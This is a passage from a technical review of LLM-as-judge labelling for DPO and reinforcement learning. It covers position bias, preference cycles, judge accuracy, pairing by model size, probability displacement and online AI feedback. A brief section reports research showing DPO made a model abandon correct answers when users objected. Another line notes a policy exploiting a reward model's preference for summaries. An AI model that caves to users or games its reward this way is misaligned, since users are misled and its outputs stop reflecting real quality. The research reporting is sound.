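Scoring and direct comparison can also contradict each other. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe judges that score one answer higher and then pick the other in a direct comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly on a reward for consistency between its scores and its comparisons. It agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a test set, against 74.5% without that stage of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that gives two scores and a forced ranking in the same output. In training, it earned 4 points for the right ranking and lost half a point if its scores disagreed with the ranking. Arena Learning's method falls between scoring and comparing, because its judge read both answers before scoring either.

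Developers also have to decide whether to let the judge call a tie. Ties are common when the models are closely matched. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test on scientific requests, judges called 39.1% of the pairs between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 a tie. A tie yields no preference pair, so allowing ties shrinks the training set. If the judge has to pick a winner, the pair is kept, but its label may be little better than random.

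### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because it comes first or second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this bias on 439 pairs from public DPO datasets. They sent each pair twice in the same order and once with the answers swapped, then subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on repetition from the rate at which they changed on swapping. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts on repetition and 15% on swapping, its position bias is 6 percentage points.

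By this measure, recent text-writing judges have almost no position bias. Of two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one had a bias of 37 and the other 21, while none of five models from 2026 exceeded 6. Soumik likewise found almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical, although identical answers are easy to call a tie. But all eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the order.

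Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers isn't enough, so developers control the order. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of pairs and gets 80% of the others right. It compares two equally good models 100 times, and the developer always puts the trained model's answer first. The trained model wins 60 comparisons, 40 on content and 20 on position. If the order is random, the 20 position wins split evenly and each model wins about 50.

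Random order doesn't make the 20 verdicts more informative. They are now right half the time, so of 100 labels about 74 are right (64 on content and 10 by luck) and 26 are wrong, but the errors no longer favour either model. Yu proved more generally that, in reinforcement learning from comparisons, position bias leaves the average update unchanged and only makes individual updates noisier, as long as the order doesn't depend on the answers.

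The alternative is to judge every pair in both orders and discard the pairs whose verdicts conflict. In the example, this removes the 20 pairs that position decided, leaving 64 right labels and 16 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 26% to 20%, but the method takes 200 judge calls and discards a fifth of the data. Using those calls to judge 200 pairs once each, in random order, would have given 148 right labels and 52 wrong ones. If answers are easy to generate, the choice is between a smaller, cleaner dataset and a larger, noisier one.

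Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order mostly removes close comparisons. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), judges compared school texts that teachers had already ranked by readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that the teachers placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest ones.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers keeps every pair. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this for 50 open models on eight benchmarks, and mean accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on the adversarial part of LLMBar, it fell from 48.3% to 45.6%, further below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges tended to favour the longer answer, which was usually wrong. Without averaging, position bias had made some of their verdicts random, and on those pairs random verdicts were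 more accurate than favouring the longer answer.

### Cycles

Sometimes a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these verdicts, because A would need a higher reward than itself. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these three pairs minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same score, so it learns nothing from them about which answer is best.

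Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted inconsistent triples of this kind among three models' answers to the same prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they appeared on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they appeared on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared. Random verdicts would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing.

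A judge's inconsistent preferences can distort a ranking based on a single opponent. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat a fixed baseline, and Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the order. When every model played every other and a Bradley-Terry model combined the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Arena Learning also computed its ratings this way. This method improves the ranking but doesn't correct the individual verdicts used for training.

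Strict cycles may be rarer with newer judges. Brocai and Becker had six small recent models judge each pair in both orders on two datasets, counted conflicting verdicts as ties, and found no strict cycles. In most of the inconsistent triples, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. That can be reasonable if two differences too small for the judge to detect add up to one it can detect.

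### Agreement with people

Researchers usually measure a judge by how often its verdict matches a person's. The 2023 figure for GPT-4, more than 80%, is based on 3,300 comparisons of six models' answers to 80 questions, made by human experts who were mostly graduate students. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made these comparisons public.

That figure excludes ties. *MindTailor* (2026) notes that people in the original study agreed with one another on about 81% of pairs when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The same judge can therefore score very differently depending on whether the researcher counts ties.

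Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions as before. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The best judge in Soumik's study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used a rubric and reasoning and judged each pair in both orders. It agreed with people 71.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549. It could also declare ties, which lowers chance agreement to about 36%.

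Kappa doesn't show whether a judge more often fails good answers or passes bad ones. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), judges decided whether answers met individual criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest kappa against experts, 0.726, but the benchmark's developers chose GPT-5.4, with 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed answers about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4 made the two errors nearly equally often.

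A judge can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of conversations, planting a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. To score a point, a judge had to pick the better conversation, locate the flawed turn and name the flaw from a list of seven types. With five-turn conversations, random guessing would get all three right one time in 70, but would pick the better conversation half the time. The 21 judges tested spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, and rewriting the prompt for one mid-ranked judge did not make it as good as the best judges at the same cost.

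Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests whether a judge contradicts itself, and describes the result as a strong proxy for accuracy. It also found considerable instability in human annotators. Brocai and Becker are more sceptical. Across their twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.90 for consistency on the most distant pairs. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers and never form a cycle, but they can still be wrong much of the time.

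### How accurate current judges are

Subramanian's results from November 2026 cover several kinds of pair. In RewardBench 2, a judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% elsewhere. The MT-Bench column shows agreement with human preferences, excluding ties.

| Judge (% correct) | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 81.5 |
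| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | – |

On MT-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter model scores within 2 points of GPT-5.6, and both agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but on JudgeBench the two models are 19 points apart. Human preferences on ordinary chat questions are too noisy to separate good judges from mediocre ones, so a developer who checks judges only against these preferences could easily miss a large difference in how well they recognise correct answers.

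Many open models are much weaker than those in the table. The 50 that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested had a mean accuracy of 54.5% on JudgeBench, even after averaging over both orders. On adversarial LLMBar, the same models' verdicts were right only 45.6% of the time, but a small classifier trained on their internal activations reached 84.6%. Some of the classifier's accuracy came from surface features such as length, but it still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of those they could measure. The models evidently contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect.

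The figures from Lukassen and colleagues may be the most relevant to training, because their pairs came from datasets made for DPO. The five 2026 models matched the datasets' labels on 72% to 80% of pairs, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. Some of the labels are doubtful, so the true accuracy could be higher. It seems fair to expect a good current judge to err on 10% to 25% of realistic training pairs.

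### Why a good ranking does not prove good labels

Luo and colleagues justified their choice of Llama-3-70B as judge by comparing the ratings it produced with those from human votes in Chatbot Arena. The average consistency was 98.79%, which they took as evidence that the judge could also generate training data.

The 98.79% is the mean of three figures. The first is the rank correlation between the two lists of models, which was 99.23%. The other two account for the ratings' margins of error, and measure agreement on the order of models (99.11%) and how clearly the ratings separate them (98.02%). All three are based on ratings of finished models, each rated over thousands of battles, and none measures how often verdicts on single pairs are correct.

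A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose model A truly gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge errs on 30% of pairs, whichever model deserves to win. Over 2,000 battles the expected results are:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is better | 840 | 360 | 1,200 |
| B's answer is better | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 1,080 | 920 | 2,000 |

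A's observed win rate is 54% (1,080 of 2,000). The standard error, the random variation to expect in that figure, is about 1.1 points, so A's lead over 50% is about 3.6 standard errors. The judge would rank the models in the wrong order in only about one of every 6,000 such experiments. But 600 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, including 39% of the labels that favor B.

In general, if A is truly better on a share $p$ of prompts and the judge's error rate is $e$, A's expected win rate is

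$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The judge's errors shrink the better model's lead but don't reverse it unless the judge is wrong more than half the time. With enough battles, even a judge with a 45% error rate would rank the two models correctly. More battles don't make the preference labels more accurate, though, because each pair keeps whatever error the judge made on it.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to err against either model. If the judge errs on 40% of the prompts where A is better and 15% of those where B is better, its overall error rate is still 30%, but A wins only 42% of battles and the ranking is wrong. Bias can also produce an accurate ranking from inaccurate labels. A judge that always picked A would rank the models correctly but mislabel 40% of the pairs. Arena Learning's DPO data could have this problem, since it contains many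 wins for large models over small ones.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings were much worse when the errors fell on pairs whose two items differed greatly in quality. Pair accuracy therefore can't predict ranking accuracy without information about which pairs the judge gets wrong.

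A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models. In the human ratings that Luo and colleagues used, GPT-4o was 257 points ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which implies winning 81% of battles. Their judge put the gap at 501 points, which implies winning 95%. The prompts were different, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong. But despite a nearly perfect rank correlation, the two sets of ratings differed greatly on how often the weaker model gives the better answer.

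To measure the error rate of a judge's labels, a developer has to check individual labels, preferably on the same kind of pairs that the model will train on. A random sample of 400 would measure a 30% error rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The checkers also make mistakes, and if a checker is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the judge, the two will disagree on 34% of pairs. A single person's labels would therefore make this judge look worse than it is.

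## Choosing which answers to pair, and how far apart they should be

To turn a judge's verdicts into a DPO dataset, the developer has to choose which pairs of answers to train on. If four models each answer a prompt, their answers form six possible pairs. The choice affects how accurate the judge needs to be, because a pair with an obvious winner is easier to label correctly than a close pair. Some recipes use no judge and label each pair by which model wrote which answer.

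### Best against worst, and what to do with ties

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, set the pattern for most later recipes. Its creators collected four answers to each prompt from a varied pool of models and had GPT-4 score them. Developers usually took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. Tülu 3 followed the same plan in 2024 with stronger models. Its team gathered answers to 271,000 prompts from models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the best answer with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scoring alone cost about 10,000 dollars.

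If the best answer in a set is the preferred one, the rejected answer can be the worst or a random one from the rest. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods did about equally well. In their own tests, they ranked five answers per prompt with a reward model and paired the best with a lower-ranked one. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.5 when the rejected answer was the worst and 33.6 when it was the second-best. On GSM8K the difference was 1.4 points. The worst answer therefore seems a slightly better choice, and it is also the easiest for the judge to tell apart from the best.

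Most pipelines drop ties. If a developer kept them and picked the winners at random, half of these pairs would contribute $-\log\sigma(z)$ to the DPO loss and the other half $-\log\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the β-weighted gap inside the loss. The average is lowest at $z=0$, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at $z=1$. Ties would therefore teach the model no preference and would only penalize changes in the relative probability of the two answers.

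A correctly labeled pair may teach the model less when the chosen answer is only slightly better than the rejected one, as in the pairs that Arena Learning's minimum gaps remove. This effect looks small, though. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and swapped in worse rejected ones, which nearly doubled the gap or widened it even more, but AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

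### Improving a model with weaker models' answers

Geng and colleagues tested how much of the Tülu 3 recipe was necessary. They kept its prompts and its starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Without using a judge, they took every chosen answer from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

| DPO data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
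| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5, so the trained model ended almost 6 points above the model whose answers it had learned to prefer. Generating the data took about 6% of the computation needed for Tülu 3's answers. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on that model's own judged data gave 54.8.

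AlpacaEval 2, which relies on a judge, accounted for about a third of the gain. On the other ten benchmarks, the average rose from 61.7 to 66.1 with either the Qwen pairs or the Tülu 3 data, so the tie between the two doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

However, the 3B model was weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 on that benchmark could partly be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pairs are a cleaner example because Llama 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on its answers as winners raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

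To find out how large the gap should be, the team built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale. Benchmark results rose with the average gap between winner and loser until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. But pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than it was before training.

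The most direct evidence on the value of a judge comes from relabelling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs and reversed the rest. These reversals changed the average score by only half a point, with TruthfulQA rising by 4.7 and MATH falling by 2.0. On these pairs, a strong judge's labels were no better overall than labels based only on which model was larger.

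That doesn't make wrong labels harmless. Nobody checked which label was right when the two disagreed, and many of those pairs may have been close calls. The pairs also came from models that clearly differed in ability, where a judge adds the least information.

### Why the difference can be enough

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, so it helps only if they are better than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In experiments with Qwen models, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved performance more than fine-tuning on answers from the 72B model.

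A formula from Pan and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the chosen answers follow one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones another, $\pi_l$, independently of each other. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the ratio between the winners' and losers' distributions matters. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 60% of its answers, and is trained on winners that do so 40% of the time and losers that do so 20% of the time. Fine-tuning on the winners alone would pull the model down towards 40%. In the formula, with β set to 1 for simplicity, checking is twice as common among the winners as among the losers, so its weight doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. Not checking is three-quarters as common, so its weight falls from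 0.4 to 0.3. After rescaling, the model checks its arithmetic 80% of the time, which is more often than either the winners or the losers do.

The same extrapolation applies to any trait that differs between winners and losers, including useless ones such as bold headings. A β of 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power, which would push the model to check almost every time. Real training stops well before this minimum.

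Geng and colleagues also proved, for the much simpler case of logistic regression, that weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each model is a vector that sorts points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70% and 72 degrees gives 60%.

Suppose a student with 80% accuracy trains to prefer the labels of a 70% accurate teacher to those of a 60% accurate one. On average, each update moves the student's arrow along the difference between the teachers' unit-length arrows, $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The better teacher's arrow has a component of 0.59 in the correct direction and the worse one's has 0.31, so the difference has a component of 0.28 in that direction, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors also enter the update, but in a space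 with thousands of dimensions they rarely line up with the student's existing errors, so a short move usually brings the student closer to the correct arrow. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve this student.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the errors don't overlap, the best stopping point in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Endless training would turn the student's arrow to match the difference itself, which is right just 57% of the time. The proof explains why weak pairs can help and why training should stop early, but it doesn't predict gains as large as those in the experiments.

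### How good the winner has to be

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap between it and the rejected one. They trained the same Tülu model on datasets with nearly equal gaps but better or worse chosen answers. The better answers raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, several times the benefit they found from using worse rejected answers.

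The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters when the winners are much worse than the model in training. When the winners came from the 1.5B Qwen model, whose own average was 45.8, the gain was smaller than the gap between winners and losers predicted. Above the starting model's level, better winners made little difference to the average. Some of Pan and colleagues' lower-quality winners may have been below that level. The benchmark matters too, since the change that added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 added only 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K. Winners should be at least about as good as the model's own answers, and beyond that the benefit of better ones seems to depend on the task.

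### What open recipes do now

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, documents the most complete recent recipe. Its developers first tried to update the UltraFeedback method by using GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the judge and newer models to write the answers. Training on the resulting data gave an average score of 55.4 across nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the older data. They suspected that the newer models were all so good that the winning and losing answers hardly differed in quality.

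| DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average over 9 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 51.9 |
| Older judged data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Deliberately adding bad answers helped more than upgrading both the judge and the generators. Combining judged pairs with the size rule worked best, but more than two-thirds of the combination's lead over the size rule alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

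The final dataset contained 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, and 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. Both methods favoured long answers, so the developers kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also tuned the size of the dataset, since some scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stagnated or fell.

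For the reasoning version of the model, the team used only the size rule, partly because few open models showed their reasoning. Fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with those answers as the winners raised it to 72.9.

Other developers still rely on judges. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes more than 200,000 pairs labelled by a frontier model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of over 100,000 pairs, in which an in-house reward model scored the writing samples and people labelled the pairs for training the model to follow constraints such as length limits. For agents, which act over many steps, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends comparing two actions taken from the same page state. If one attempt set a priority field to "High" as instructed and another set it to "Low", the pair covers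 only that decision, and DPO doesn't penalise the correct steps around it.

### The cost of using model names as labels

When one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, anything that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out by how much. If the larger model uses a trait in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$, then a rule that looks only at this trait picks the winner with accuracy

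$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model writes bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the winner can be identified from bullet points alone 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from these two models doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. With a varied pool of models, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the losing answer, which weakens the link between bullet points and winning.

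Their experiments supported the size rule much less than those of Geng and colleagues did. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original judged data raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on new answers to the same prompts from single pairs of models lowered that score by a mean of 0.14 points. The original data had used both a judge and more generators. For three of four other models, using nine generators without a judge roughly doubled or tripled the small gains from single pairs, but the gains were still well below those from the judged data. So the variety of generators explains part of the difference, and the judge may explain some of the rest.

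It is still unclear why the size rule worked so well for one team and so poorly for the other. The teams trained different models, had different models write the answers, and used different benchmarks.

Choosing winners by model name can also pass on a trait that nobody notices in the answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on the size-rule pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in to users far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model picked up this tendency even though the data contained no examples of it. The judged pairs produced less than half of the full dataset's increase, probably because their winners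 came from many models.

### How DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two changes in log-probability, $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. The loss is the same whether the winner's log-probability rises by 10 and the loser's stays the same, or the winner's falls by 5 and the loser's falls by 15, because the gap is 10 in both cases. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, pushing the loser's probability towards zero can minimise the loss whatever happens to the winner's.

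Training that makes the loser less likely can also make the winner less likely, because a language model uses the same weights for every answer and the two answers in a pair often share much of their wording. If each answer's probability could be adjusted separately, training on the pair would still raise the winner's. When both answers become less likely, the probability they lose goes to answers outside the dataset, which no judge has compared, since all probabilities must add up to one.

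*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell on held-out test data after DPO. In experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass over the data kept losing probability through the next three passes. A modified loss, which restrains the model more strongly on chosen answers that have lost probability, reduced this share to 4.21%.

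A drop in the chosen answer's probability isn't always a problem. When the chosen answers are mediocre, the model has to move beyond them to improve, and some of their probability can go to better answers. The danger is greatest when both answers are better than anything the model would write. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in the two datasets that did harm, where the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. They suspect that the training was suppressing good behaviour, but they did not test this separately.

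Because the answers share weights, the result also depends on how often each pair appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable number, so making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO increases the average reward. With fifty comparisons between the first and third answers and only five of each other pair, it ranks the best answer last. The true preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer who compares answers from some pairs of models much more often than others can distort the result even with a good judge.

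### On-policy answers, where the size rule stops working

Most of the pairs discussed so far were off-policy, written by models other than the one in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual objection that as the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones in the dataset, so the loss corrects mistakes the policy no longer makes. Online DPO avoids this by sampling several answers from the current policy at each step, scoring them, and pairing the best with the worst.

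The experiments with Qwen and Llama answers show that off-policy pairs can work well, but a few on-policy answers may still help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. When the preferred answers were high-quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points. When the preferred answers were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

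Pan and colleagues proved that when only the losers come from the current policy, the winners stay fixed and β is small, DPO is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Lowering the log-probability of samples drawn from the model itself has no effect on average, so training is left only with raising the probability of the winners. In their experiment, the two methods had similar AlpacaEval 2 scores, 37.6 for this form of DPO and 35.8 for fine-tuning. The absolute quality of the winners therefore matters again, because the model is learning to imitate them.

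The preferred answer in a pair can also come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on the same answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. For safety training, the Index SLM developers used a system prompt to make their model write refusals, then used these instead of human-written refusals as the preferred answers.

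The size rule can't rank two answers that come from the same model under the same conditions, so another signal, such as an answer key, has to separate them. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled pairs of mathematical solutions from one 4-billion-parameter model to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0. But all the other combinations of correct and incorrect solutions helped a little too, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, so the correctness labels account for only part of the gain.

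In the same study, a judge helped choose the pairs as well as label them. It rated the reasoning in each solution from two models of different sizes, and the team kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on the 5,000 best pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. Careful selection may help less in online DPO, where *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared several ways of picking pairs from the current policy's answers and found little advantage over choosing at random.

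For open-ended requests, a judge still has to rank the model's own answers, directly or through a reward model. Pairs of these answers are likely among the hardest to judge, because two samples from one model tend to be closer in quality than an answer from a 3B model and one from a 1.5B model.

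## Using the judge's comparisons as a live reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, and each one needs a reward. Developers can collect a judge's verdicts beforehand and train a reward model to imitate them, as Arena Learning did before PPO, or they can call the judge on the new answers during training.

### A reward model or a live judge

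A reward model can be trained on relatively few verdicts (about 20,000 pairs in Arena Learning's first round) and then needs no further calls to the judge. It is also fast because it outputs a number instead of text.

A reward model trained on the judge's comparisons is an imperfect copy of the judge. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that the reward model learns from answers collected before the policy's training, while the policy's answers keep changing, so its scores may become less reliable. The reward model also repeats its mistakes. If it overrates answers that end with a summary, it does so on every prompt, and the policy can learn to always add one.

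Training a reward model to copy the judge can also remove some errors. If the judge reverses verdicts at random, a reward model trained on many similar pairs tends to learn the majority verdict. A live judge makes new random errors throughout training, and these average out only over many updates or repeated verdicts.

A live judge also needs far more computing power. Liu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 32 GPUs and needed another 32 to run a reasoning judge of similar size. Each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens, and the judge could write up to 4,096 tokens to assess it. A full run took about 120 hours.

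Developers can change what a live judge rewards by editing its prompt. Guo's team told their judge to prefer answers that were "helpful and short", then "helpful and very short". The trained model's answers shrank from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Human ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the starting model's 3.19. With a reward model, the team would have had to relabel the pairs and retrain the reward model.

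*D2PO* (2024) describes a compromise in which a cheaper evaluation model labels the policy's new answers, and fresh labels from a trusted source keep the evaluation model up to date. With these updates, the evaluation model gave reliable labels, and the method needed fewer trusted labels overall. But retraining a reward model alongside the policy complicates the pipeline, and most developers leave the reward model fixed.

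### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues used a live judge for online DPO, a method they call online AI feedback. The model writes two answers to each prompt. The judge compares them in both orders, and the average of its two assessments decides the winner.

The trained model was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on stored pairs that people had labelled.

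| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Ordinary DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summarisation, ordinary DPO got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The two methods differed in both the answers they trained on and the source of the labels, so we can't tell how much the live judge contributed.

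In another experiment, the team ran online DPO twice on fresh answers, once with PaLM 2-L labelling them as a live judge and once with labels from a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's earlier verdicts. The model trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with the live judge. The training algorithm was the same, so most of this difference probably comes from the reward model's errors. However, another AI model, Gemini Pro, picked the winners, and the team never updated the reward model. The model trained with the live judge also tended to write longer answers, which evaluators often favour. In a separate comparison, though, human raters still preferred its answers to those of the same length from other methods.

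The better labels required many calls to the judge. Guo and colleagues estimate that it took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs, to visibly change the model's behaviour. That is about 13 times as many pairs as Arena Learning's first reward model needed, and the judge read each pair twice.

### Win rates as rewards

GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group, but a comparison only picks the better of two. The usual solution is to reward each answer with the share of its group that it beats. For a group of $G$ answers, the reward is

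$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

where the term in brackets counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the policy writes four answers whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. The judge compares all six pairs, and GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantages.

| Answer | Reward, all verdicts correct | Advantage | Reward if D wrongly beats A | Advantage |
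|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.34 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.45 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 1/3 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1/3 | −1 |

After the mistake, training no longer separates A from B or C from D, but it still makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely. If A and D had been the only two answers, as in a step of online DPO, the same mistake would have reversed the entire update. The wrong verdict also creates a cycle (A beats B, B beats D and D beats A), but the win rates are still useful.

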